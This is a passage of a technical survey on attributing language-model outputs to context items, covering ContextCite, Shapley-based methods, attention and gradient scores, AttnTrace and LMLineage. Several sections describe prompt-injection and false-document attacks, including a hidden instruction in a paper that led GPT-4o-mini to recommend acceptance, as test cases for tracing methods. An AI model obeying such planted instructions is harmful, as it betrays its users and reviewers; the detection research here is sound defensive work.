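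Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short passages and a question about a heat-sensitive coating that only the seventh passage could answer. They computed the effect of the seventh passage exactly and kept that passage in place while they sketched the rest. Over 128 trials with eight sketches each, their method's estimates varied less than those from an older type of sketch with the same budget, and the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four degrees they examined. These results are consistent with stability, but they come from one prompt and one small model, and the sketches estimated only the effects of the 11 irrelevant passages. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that deleting each of the 12 passages in turn might have been faster.

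The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the removal of single items only. A smooth version of the refund example is $\phi(w) = 6(1-w_C)(1-w_A w_B)$. The product $w_A w_B$ is 0 whenever one of the two documents is fully present, so even a perfect estimate gives A and B scores of 0.
- It describes masking an item in place. Deleting the item's text and closing the gap can have a slightly different effect.
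- It requires gradients and higher derivatives, so it can't run on a service that returns only text or probabilities. Each evaluation also costs more than an ordinary run.
- The actual error bound is $\varepsilon$ multiplied by $\alpha(4)$. If $\alpha(4)$ is large for a particular model and prompt, the guarantee is weak, and no one has shown that it is small for long prompts or large models.

### Fitting a surrogate to random removals

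ContextCite removes many items at a time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute its scores as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ items, usually sentences.
2. Make a random version of the context by keeping each item with probability one half, and repeat this to get, for example, 32 versions.
3. For each version, compute the probability of the original response or of a chosen span within it.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds.
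5. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the log-odds from which items were present, with a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero.
6. Use the fitted weights as the attribution scores.

The penalised fit in step 5, called *LASSO*, lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are items. An ordinary fit would need at least one run for each unknown weight. In one ContextCite example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica, because only two sentences had much effect on the reply. If only $k$ of the $d$ items matter and their effects add up, the number of runs needed grows as $k \log d$, so for a fixed $k$, going from 100 sentences to 1,000 increases it by about half.

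Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked how often this condition holds. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. When Llama-3-8B summarized news articles or answered questions about Wikipedia pages, usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. Because they removed one sentence at a time, duplicates such as A and B would both count as irrelevant. The surrogate predicted the effects of removals less well when they scored individual words instead of sentences, possibly because a statement depends on many words and because words depend strongly on one another.

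In the ContextCite paper's own tests, the method with 32 runs matched or outperformed leave-one-out scores and scores from attention, gradients and text similarity. It also ranked planted instructions highest more than 95% of the time in tests on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides commands in a document the model will read. Some of these tests were small, with only 20 pairs of contexts and questions in the set of handwritten attacks. A single planted sentence that changes the whole reply is also an easy case for a linear surrogate, and the method did worse when an attack had only a subtle effect. In one example, a planted instruction to mention 10-ball added one wrong detail to Phi-3-mini's otherwise ordinary answer about a pool player. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence in the top three, but not first.

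A ContextCite weight estimates how much an item adds when each other item has an even chance of being present. In a context of 98 sentences, nearly all the random versions contain between 39 and 59 of them. A version missing just one sentence, the case a leave-one-out score measures, will essentially never occur. The weights are therefore most useful for predicting what happens when much of the context is removed, for example when a system has to shorten a long conversation. Removing half the sentences can also damage the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

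Random removal reveals some of the influence that leave-one-out scores miss. A and B are both absent from a quarter of the random versions, so the fit can capture the effect of losing the policy. The more copies there are, the less likely a random version is to omit them all. If five documents state the policy, the chance is 1 in 32, so 32 runs have a 36% chance of never omitting all five. The data would then contain no sign that the policy had any influence. Even a fit to every possible subset would give each of the five copies a weight of only about 0.19, compared with 1.5 for each of two copies.

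The LASSO penalty reduces these weights further. In the two-copy example, with every subset counted equally, it subtracts the same amount from all three non-zero weights. A strong enough penalty reduces the weights of both policy documents to 0 and leaves C with a weight of 3, so the sparse result assigns nothing to the policy on which the refund depends. Applying the penalty setting of 0.01 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used directly to this example lowers each weight by only 0.04, so the linear form is the main source of error at that setting.

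Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many items contain the same information. They suggest holding a few random removals out of the fit and checking how well the surrogate predicts them, for instance by rank correlation. Rank correlation might not reveal the surrogate's error in the refund example. The surrogate predicts at least 4.5 for every subset whose true value is 6 and at most 3 for every subset whose true value is 0, so it always ranks the first group above the second. Comparing the predicted and actual values directly would reveal the error of 3 when both policy documents are missing.

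The 32 runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used to attribute every statement in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that they take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. ContextCite therefore takes less compute than exact leave-one-out scoring when a context has hundreds of sentences, but not when it has ten.

### Sharing credit

Suppose the airline's system paid the publishers of A and B each time their documents helped to answer a customer. Leave-one-out scores would pay both of them nothing, although an answer without either document would fail. The Shapley value suits this kind of problem because it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, use as their definition of fairness:

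- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of the full context, as 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 6 does here.
- *Symmetry*: two items that make the same difference to every subset get the same score, as A and B do.
- *Null player*: an item that never makes a difference gets 0, as D does.
- *Additivity*: if the measure is the sum of two measures, such as the log-probabilities of two sentences, an item's score is the sum of its scores for each.

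These conditions determine how credit is shared for a given measure, but not whether the measure is suitable, and the result can conflict with other ideas of fairness. With five copies of the policy instead of two, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.2 and C has a value of 5. Together, the copies now receive 1 instead of 2, though the answer needs the policy as much as before. With more copies, it is more likely that at least one is added before C, so C more often completes the set and receives the credit.

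Exact Shapley values require the measure for every subset of the items. That is 16 subsets for four items, about a million for 20, and about two trillion for 41, the average number of sentences in the HotpotQA examples used to test AttriBoT. The usual remedy is to sample. One approach draws random orders and averages each item's contribution. Another, *Kernel SHAP*, fits a linear surrogate but gives each subset a particular weight. For a subset with $s$ of the $d$ items, the weight is

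$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}.$$

With four items, each subset of one or three items has a weight of 0.25 and each subset of two has a weight of 0.125. The empty and full contexts have infinite weight, so the fit must match them exactly. In the refund example, fitting all the subsets with these weights gives 1, 1, 4 and 0 instead of 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 0. The Shapley values therefore differ from the unpenalised surrogate weights in this example only because the subsets are weighted differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two estimators and found that removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the response's probability more than removing those the other estimator ranked highest, especially when few runs were available.

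Patel and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by changing the measure. Their method, MaxShapley, uses a language model as a judge to split an answer into key points, give each point a weight, and score how well each source supports it. The value of a set of sources is then

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{i,j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of key point $j$ and $v_{i,j}$ is the support that source $i$ gives it. Only the best source in the set counts for each point, so a second source with the same information adds nothing. The Shapley values of this measure need no sampling. For each key point, one sorts the sources by support and divides each slice of support equally among the sources that reach it.

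Suppose the key points in the refund example are "the policy allows refunds" and "the booking date qualifies", each with a weight of 3. If A's support for the policy point is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, they split the first 0.8 equally and the last 0.2 goes to A. A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, and multiplying by the weight gives 1.8 and 1.2. C fully supports the booking date point and gets 3. If A and B both fully supported the policy point, they would get 1.5 each.

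These scores differ from the earlier Shapley values of 1, 1 and 4 because they measure something different. Under MaxShapley, the policy document alone is worth 3 because it supports one of two key points. In the original example, it was worth nothing without the booking date because the model wouldn't have promised a refund. MaxShapley doesn't test how removing a source changes the answer, since it doesn't rerun the model that wrote it. Its scores are therefore corroborative, and a source can score highly even if the model ignored it.

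On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need several sources, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed for an exact calculation. The sources it chose had an overlap of 0.88 with human labels, where 1 means identical sets. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens for similar quality. Across their tests, Patel and colleagues also compared MaxShapley's rankings with exact Shapley values computed by generating a new answer from each subset of sources and having a judge grade it. Kendall's τ was above 0.5, meaning the two methods put more than about three quarters of the pairs in the same order.

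Paying publishers by score gives them a reason to exploit the rule. If A and B have full support and A's publisher adds an exact copy of A, MaxShapley gives each of the three policy documents a score of 1.0. The publisher's total rises from 1.5 to 2.0, although the copy adds no information. To prevent this, a payment system would have to merge copies from the same publisher before scoring.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the model with something for which Shapley values are easy to calculate. The method stores every context token together with a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the words before that token. For a token in the response, it finds the stored hidden states most similar to the one at that point in the response, and predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens stored with them. A context token gets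 credit when adding it to a subset of the context tokens changes the prediction from wrong to right.

The resulting Shapley values are exact for this lookup procedure and require no removal runs on the language model, but they are not the language model's Shapley values. Under the voting rule, a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. The booking record C therefore receives no positive credit for the word "refund" unless it contains that word, even though the promise depends on the date in the record.

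Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley is good at finding the passage that contains a marked word or phrase. On QuoteSum, whose 1,319 examples link short answers to the passages they come from, it chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Comparing hidden states directly reached 83.9%. On news summaries, they also removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the summary fell. With the Llama model, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.88 for ContextCite with eight runs and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs. With Mistral-7B, the corresponding falls were 1.33, 0.91 and 1.48. TokenShapley was thus better at finding matching words than at finding the sentences whose removal changed the output most.

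### Removing several items together

These scores don't measure what would happen if the refund policy were missing altogether. Measuring that requires removing A and B together, which takes only one extra run and gives a fall of 6. But it is hard to know which items to remove together. A context of 41 sentences contains 820 pairs and 10,660 groups of three, so testing all of them would take far more runs than computing the leave-one-out scores.

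Adding terms for pairs of items makes the surrogate more accurate. In the refund example, the true value is $6ac + 6bc - 6abc$. A surrogate with a weight for every item and every pair predicts 0.75 when A and B are both missing, much closer to the true value of 0 than the earlier prediction of 3. The prediction is still not exact because the formula also has a term that combines all three items. For 41 sentences, such a surrogate has 862 unknowns instead of 42, so it needs many more runs unless most of the interactions are zero.

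Finding items with the same content first, then removing each group of duplicates as one unit, may take less computation. If A and B form one unit P, the leave-one-out scores are 6 for P and 6 for C, and the Shapley values are 3 and 3. The refund policy no longer scores 0, but the scores can't show whether the agent took it from A or from B.

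## Estimating influence from attention and gradients

Removal methods need a new model run for each altered context. Scores based on attention weights or gradients usually need only one or a few passes through the model, which makes them attractive for long contexts. However, each kind relies on an approximation that can fail.

### How attention moves information

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. One part of each layer processes every token separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens using several *heads* that work in parallel.

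For the token it is processing, a head computes a *query* vector $q$. For that token and each earlier one, it also computes a *key* vector $k_i$, which it compares with the query, and a *value* vector $v_i$, which holds the content it can move. The attention weights $\lambda_i$ and the head's output $o$ are

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i,$$

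where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens.

The simplest attention score averages all of them. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, define this average for context token $i$. For a response of $n$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, it is

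$$A_i = \frac{1}{nLH}\sum_{l,h,j} \lambda_{l,h}(i,j),$$

where $\lambda_{l,h}(i,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to context token $i$ when processing response token $j$. A context item's score is then the average or the sum of $A_i$ over its tokens, and the two can disagree. Suppose the tokens of a 20-token sentence have an average weight of 0.002 and those of a 400-token document have an average weight of 0.0005. The sentence ranks first by average, but the document ranks first by sum, with 0.20 against 0.04.

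Simply averaging attention weights can be a good way to find supporting text. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) averaged attention over all layers and heads to match each sentence of a medical summary with its source sentences. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of chosen sentences that were right) and recall (the share of right sentences that were chosen), was above 92% for radiology reports and 88% for conversations between doctors and patients. These results are for corroborative attribution, and they don't show that removing the source sentences would have changed the summary. The same attention weights were less dependable for flagging unsupported sentences. The chance that a supported sentence scored above an unsupported one was 0.77 for a model trained further on medical data and 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, compared with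 0.5 for guessing.

### Why a high weight can have a small effect

The table describes one head at the point where the airline agent is about to write "refund", with only three tokens in the context. The fourth column shows how much each token's value would raise the model's raw score for "refund" if the head gave that token all of its weight.

| Token | Match between query and key | Attention weight | Effect of its value | Weight times effect |
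|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 | 0.705 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "insured" | 2 | 0.260 | 4.0 | 1.04 |
| "hello" | 0 | 0.035 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The full stop has the highest attention weight but adds almost nothing to the score for "refund", because its value vector contains little related to that word. Deleting the full stop raises the score from 1.11 to 3.52, so its removal effect is negative. The score rises because the remaining weights must still add up to 1, which increases the weight of "insured" to 0.881.

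Later layers can also cancel what a head adds. If a later layer subtracted 1.0 from the score for "refund" in response to the word "insured", the net effect of "insured" would be only 0.04, but its attention weight in the earlier head would still be 0.260.

Attention scores are also harder to interpret because a token's vector gradually absorbs information from the tokens before it. A head that gives a high weight to the word "eligible" in turn 24 of the airline conversation may be moving information that came from the insurance field in turn 9, even though the score is assigned to turn 24.

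Some tokens attract attention whatever the text is about, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Wang and colleagues observed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the whole sentence. If so, a real full stop may carry much more content than the one in the table, but we can't tell whether it does from its attention weight alone.

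### The dispute of 2019

Before current language models existed, researchers argued over whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks that classified texts, answered questions by choosing among a few options, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

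"Attention is not Explanation" first tested whether attention ranked words in the same order as other measures of importance. Averaged over each dataset or class, Kendall's τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, and between attention and gradients from 0.08 to 0.47. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simpler component that processed each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the BiLSTM, which mixes information from all the words before the attention layer weighs them.

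Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely affected the prediction. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output nearly the same, within 0.01 for classification. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. There were exceptions, such as identifying patients with diabetes from hospital records, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

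In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter. In networks that sorted texts into five or ten classes, they set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final classification step again. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random one. But in their main type of network, for 84% to 90% of the texts in each dataset, neither change altered the chosen class.

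They then removed inputs in order of importance until the chosen class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In networks without such mixing, attention did at least as well as gradients. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient often worked slightly better than using the gradient alone, and later hybrid methods developed this idea.

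Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights treated each weight as a free number, although a working network uses the same learned parameters to produce the weights for every text. Finding other weights that give the same prediction for one text doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions across all texts while using different attention. They found such networks, but the resulting weights worked poorly when used to guide a simpler classifier, which suggests that the original weights did contain useful information. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a later attempt to extend this training to question answering and sentence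 comparison, where it failed to produce different attention.

These experiments showed that an attention heat-map can't be treated as an explanation without being tested. They are weaker evidence about current models, because the networks studied were a small fraction of the size, usually had one or two attention layers, and chose from a short list of labels. Serrano and Smith warned that other forms of attention might behave differently, and that a change in the chosen label would be too crude a test for models that generate text. The question for those models is whether some combination of their many attention heads can predict how removing a context item changes the output.

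### AT2: learning a weight for each head

Plain averaging counts every head equally, though some copy facts from the context and others track punctuation or position. In April 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues published AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head by comparing attention with measured removal effects. It works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and have the model answer them.
2. For each answer, record how much attention each head gave to each context token.
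3. Mask a random half of the context tokens, on average, and measure the log-odds of a sentence in the original answer. Do this 32 times per prompt.
4. Find one coefficient per head such that the combined attention to the tokens left in place predicts those log-odds.
5. For a new response, combine its attention weights using the same coefficients.

The score of item $s$ for a target span $Y$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, \text{Attn}_{lh}(s, Y),$$

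where $\text{Attn}_{lh}(s,Y)$ is the attention from $Y$ to the item in one head, summed over the item's tokens and averaged over those of $Y$, and $\theta_{lh}$ is that head's coefficient.

Suppose one head gives the insurance field a weight of 0.30 and the cancellation notice 0.05, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.60. Plain averaging ranks the notice first, with a score of 0.325 to the insurance field's 0.20. If the removals in training showed that the first head was much more informative, AT2 might learn coefficients of 2 and 0.1. The insurance field would then score 0.61 and the notice 0.16.

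The fit maximises the correlation between predicted and measured log-odds, and correlation ignores scale, so an AT2 score of 0.61 doesn't mean that removing the field would lower the log-odds by 0.61. Like ContextCite's weights, AT2's scores reflect the effect of removing about half the context, not a single item.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a text). ContextCite needs a new fit for every response, which takes at least 32 passes. At 32 passes per response, ContextCite uses as many passes as AT2's training after about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 scored a response from Llama-3.1-8B in less than half the time of one forward pass.

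Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite's removal procedure, which used 32 to 256 runs per response. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scored items, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with many runs, and it consistently outperformed plain averaging and a gradient score. Plain averaging did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked about equally well whether its training prompts came from the task being tested or from a general collection of instructions.

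The coefficients have to be fitted separately for each model, because each coefficient belongs to a particular attention head. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no obvious shortcut such as always using the middle layers.

### AttnTrace: correcting the average

AttnTrace, published in August 2025, weights all attention heads equally but changes which tokens and contexts it averages over. Wang and colleagues designed it to search contexts of thousands of words for malicious text after an attack.

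Its first correction is to average only the $K$ most-attended tokens in each passage, with $K = 5$ by default. For example, a 100-token passage with five tokens at an attention weight of 0.02 and the others at 0.0001 has a plain average of 0.0011. That is lower than the average of a passage with every token at 0.0015. Averaging only the top five tokens gives 0.02 and 0.0015, so the first passage ranks well above the second.

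The second correction deals with repeated information, which is also a problem for leave-one-out scores. Because a head's weights must add up to 1, several texts that could each have caused the response must share the weight. Suppose a head's match with a malicious token is 4 and its match with each of 50 neutral tokens is 0. A single malicious token receives a weight of 0.52, but if there are five, each receives only 0.17. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest of these weights, which is $1/m$ for $m$ tokens with identical keys.

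AttnTrace reduces this sharing by repeatedly drawing a random 40% of the passages, 30 times by default, and computing attention for the original response in each reduced context. In the example, a typical draw would contain two malicious tokens and 20 neutral ones, and each malicious token would receive 0.42. A passage's final score is the sum of its scores across the draws, divided by 30. Each passage appears in about 12 draws, so one that appears in 15 scores about a quarter higher than an identical one that appears in 12. More draws would reduce this noise.

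Wang and colleagues tested the methods on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into contexts that averaged about 11,000 words. In another, five of the 50 documents retrieved for a question contained false information written to make the model give a chosen answer. Each method returned five passages, and the table gives the precision and the time per response.

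| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | False documents (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99, 21.7 s | 0.95, 8.1 s |
| AT2 | 0.87, 2.6 s | 0.66, 1.5 s |
| Plain averaging | 0.77, 2.1 s | 0.75, 0.8 s |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94, 4.2 s | 0.77, 2.1 s |
| ContextCite | 0.72, 410.7 s | 0.74, 170.2 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 192.1 s | 0.27, 27.1 s |
| Gradient | 0.06, 8.8 s | 0.33, 1.6 s |

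AttnTrace was the most precise method in both tests. Another method scores each passage by how likely the response would be with only that passage in the context. It was nearly as precise on planted instructions and took a fifth of the time. Leave-one-out scores did badly, as expected when five texts can replace one another. The tests counted the texts the attacker had planted as the correct answers, so a method could lose points for correctly showing that removing one copy had no effect.

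A follow-up test did measure the effect of removing passages. With three copies of an instruction in the context, 77% of responses contained the attacker's answer. After Wang and colleagues removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the share fell to 1%.

AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false documents, although it had consistently done better in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that AT2's learned coefficients may not transfer well between tasks and that repeated information dilutes its scores too. The two groups also measured different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well a method predicts the effects of removing context, while Wang and colleagues counted how many planted texts it finds.

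### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. Let $F$ be the log-probability of the target span, and let $x_i$ be the *embedding* of context token $i$, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. A backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes the slope of $F$ with respect to every number in every embedding. A common score adds up the sizes of those slopes:

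$$g_i = \sum_c \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ic}}\right|,$$

where $c$ runs over the numbers in the embedding. This score measures sensitivity, and since it ignores signs, it can't distinguish a token that supports the response from one that works against it. *Gradient times input* keeps the sign and also counts the size of the embedding:

$$u_i = \sum_c x_{ic}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ic}}.$$

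This is the fall in $F$ that would follow from setting the embedding to zero if the slope stayed the same all the way down. In practice, the slope can change a great deal. Suppose the probability of "refund" depends on the strength $t$ of the insurance field's embedding, from 0 for a zeroed embedding to 1 for the original:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-9t}}.$$

Reducing the field from fully present ($t = 1$) to zero lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.047, so the log-probability falls by 3.05. But at $t = 1$ the probability is so close to 1 that a small change in $t$ hardly affects it. The slope of the log-probability there is only 0.022, so gradient times input understates the effect by a factor of more than 130. This problem, called *saturation*, is worst when the model is nearly certain, as it often is when it copies a fact from the context.

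*Integrated gradients* averages the slope along the whole path from a baseline $x'$, such as zero embeddings, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_c (x_{ic} - x'_{ic}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ic}}\, dt.$$

In practice, one averages the gradient at several points. Five points, at $t$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, give 3.04 for the insurance field, which is almost exactly the true effect. With the exact integral, all the tokens' scores add up to the difference in $F$ between the input and the baseline.

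The earlier refund example shows how these scores relate to removal scores. Documents A and B both state the policy, and C gives the booking date. If each document can be partly present, with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1, a smooth version of the measure is $6c(a + b - ab)$. With everything present, gradient times input gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and 6, which are also their leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients, starting from an empty context, gives 1, 1 and 4, which are their Shapley values. The match is exact because no variable in this formula is raised to a power. A language model's response to its embeddings is far less regular, so the match there is at best approximate.

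The choice of baseline also affects the score. A zero embedding keeps the token's position but corresponds to no word, and no text could produce the mixtures along the path. The model may therefore behave oddly on the inputs that determine the score.

Gradients agreed with leave-one-out scores better than attention did in nearly all of Jain and Wallace's small classifiers, but they did very badly in long-context tests by Wang and colleagues, who attribute this to noise in the gradients. Saturation and repeated text may also have contributed.

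### Combining attention with gradients

Attention weights show how much a head takes from a token, and gradients can show whether what it takes matters. Grad-ELLM, a method from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, multiplies the two. For the raw score $\ell$ of the next token, its score for context token $i$ at one layer is

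$$H_i = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\right),$$

where $o_c$ is one number in the attention output and $v_{ic}$ is the matching number in the token's value. The sum corresponds to the fourth column of the earlier table, the effect of the token's value on "refund". With the exact attention weights, the full stop would score 0.07 and "insured" would score 1.04.

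Grad-ELLM rescales the matches between query and key so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It uses these values instead of the exact attention weights, which tend to concentrate on very few tokens. The matches of 3, 2 and 0 become 1, 0.67 and 0, which gives "insured" a score of about 2.7 and the full stop 0.1. Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores over selected layers and combines them over the generated tokens.

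The gradient is still a local slope, so saturation in later layers can hide an effect. Setting negative results to 0 also gives a document with arguments against a refund the same score as an irrelevant one.

The method also holds attention fixed when it credits a token's content. Huang and Chan call this *fixed routing* and distinguish it from *dynamic routing*, in which the model recomputes its attention after the input changes. Removing the content of the full stop from the table while holding the attention weights fixed lowers the score for "refund" by 0.07. Deleting the token and letting the weights adjust raises the score by 2.41. An attribution score can therefore be accurate for fixed routing but have the wrong sign when someone deletes text and the model recomputes its attention.

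### Linearised replacement models

The hybrid score covers one layer at a time. A *replacement model* traces contributions through all the layers. It is a simpler network that is substituted for the original and behaves the same way on the given input. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) used this technique to study how Llama-3 8B Instruct answers questions from retrieved passages.

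The parts of each layer that process tokens separately are strongly nonlinear, so their outputs can't simply be divided among their inputs. Guo and colleagues replace each part with a *transcoder*, a network trained to approximate its output using many units, only a few of which are active at once. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale each token's vector, at their values from the original run. The computation is then linear in the active units, so the raw score of an output token divides exactly into contributions that pass from unit to unit. Adding these up by token gives a score for each pair of tokens.

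The division is exact for the replacement model but only approximate for the real one. A transcoder copies the original imperfectly, and the scores omit whatever it misses. They also omit why a head selected a token, because attention is held fixed. If the customer's word "refund" led a head to the insurance field, the field gets credit for its content, but "refund" gets none for directing the head there. The linear version is accurate only near the original input, so it may poorly predict the effect of deleting a whole document.

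Guo and colleagues turned the scores into graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated on a few tokens. A classifier trained on such graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate at detecting wrong answers than the model was when asked to judge its own answers. In a related experiment, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened early attention to the retrieved text, which raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with misleading passages. The graphs evidently contain information about how an answer arose, but neither experiment tested whether a token's score matches the effect of removing that token.

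### Computation and access

Most of these methods need far less computation per response than fitting a surrogate to removals, though some need preparation for each model.

| Method | Computation for one response | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 forward pass | None |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, given the model's internal vectors | About 64,000 forward passes |
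| AttnTrace | 30 forward passes on 40% of the context | None |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | None |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point | None |
| Grad-ELLM | A gradient for each generated token | None |
| Replacement model | A linear calculation for each output token studied | A transcoder for each layer |

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be readily available, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store them in full. For a context of 20,000 tokens and a response of 200, Llama-3.1-8B computes about 4 billion attention weights between the response and the context, which would take up 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. AT2 avoids storing them all by recomputing the relevant ones from the model's internal vectors.

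Commercial services usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities, so researchers can instead give the context and response to an open model and score its attention. Wang and colleagues did this with AttnTrace, using Llama-3.1-8B to trace responses from GPT-5. With three copies of a malicious instruction in the context, AttnTrace found 92% of the affected passages, and removing the five passages it ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%. They also had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word research paper from the internet that already contained a hidden instruction to write a favourable review. GPT-4o-mini strongly recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passages, placing the one with the instruction first.

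Planted commands are a favourable case for a stand-in model, because the same command tends to steer many models. Two models may use the context differently when they write an ordinary answer. If Llama needed a document to state a fact that GPT-5 had learned in training, Llama's attention would attribute words to the document that GPT-5 would have written without it.

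## Estimating influence from text similarity or the model's own report

When a commercial model returns only text, users can still compare each output sentence with the context or ask the model what it used. Neither method requires rerunning the model, but both give only indirect evidence of influence, and their errors often go unnoticed until someone changes the context and checks the result.

### Matching each sentence to a source

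Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, describe a program from Lenovo that runs beside an agent and records a source for each output sentence. It uses separate embedding models, which turn words or passages into vectors. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so their *cosine similarity* is close to 1. For each output sentence, the program works as follows:

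1. Compare every word of the sentence with every word of each input document.
2. In each document, find the *window*, an unbroken run of words, that best matches the sentence.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the whole sentence and each document's best window.
4. Choose the document with the highest similarity as the source.
5. Multiply the confidence already attached to the window's text by this similarity, and assign the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

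For an output sentence $s$ and a window $w$ of $\ell$ words, the score in step 2 is

$$\text{score}(w) = \sqrt{\ell}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\max_{u \in w}\cos(t,u).$$

The sum uses the closest match in the window for each word of the sentence. Both factors favour longer windows, so the formula alone would select the entire document. The search therefore has to keep windows short, and Hou and colleagues assume windows about as long as the output sentence when they estimate the computation required.

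Suppose the refund promise has a similarity of 0.70 with its best-matching window in the insurance record, 0.55 with the customer's message and 0.40 with the policy page. LMLineage chooses the insurance record. Text from outside the agent starts with a confidence of 1, so the record gets 0.70 and the model gets 0.30. If the window had instead come from an earlier reply that inherited a confidence of 0.80 from its own source, that source would get 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

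These numbers measure text similarity, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentence came from the record. A loose paraphrase can depend entirely on a document, but LMLineage would attribute much of it to the model's own knowledge because the wording changed.

### How well the matches agree with labels

Hou and colleagues tested the program on ten questions in Chinese about subjects such as travel and employment, each with web pages for Qwen3.6-35B to use. Its answers contained 71 sentences. A language model gave each sentence a provisional label for its main source (the user's prompt, the web or Qwen itself), and a human annotator reviewed the labels.

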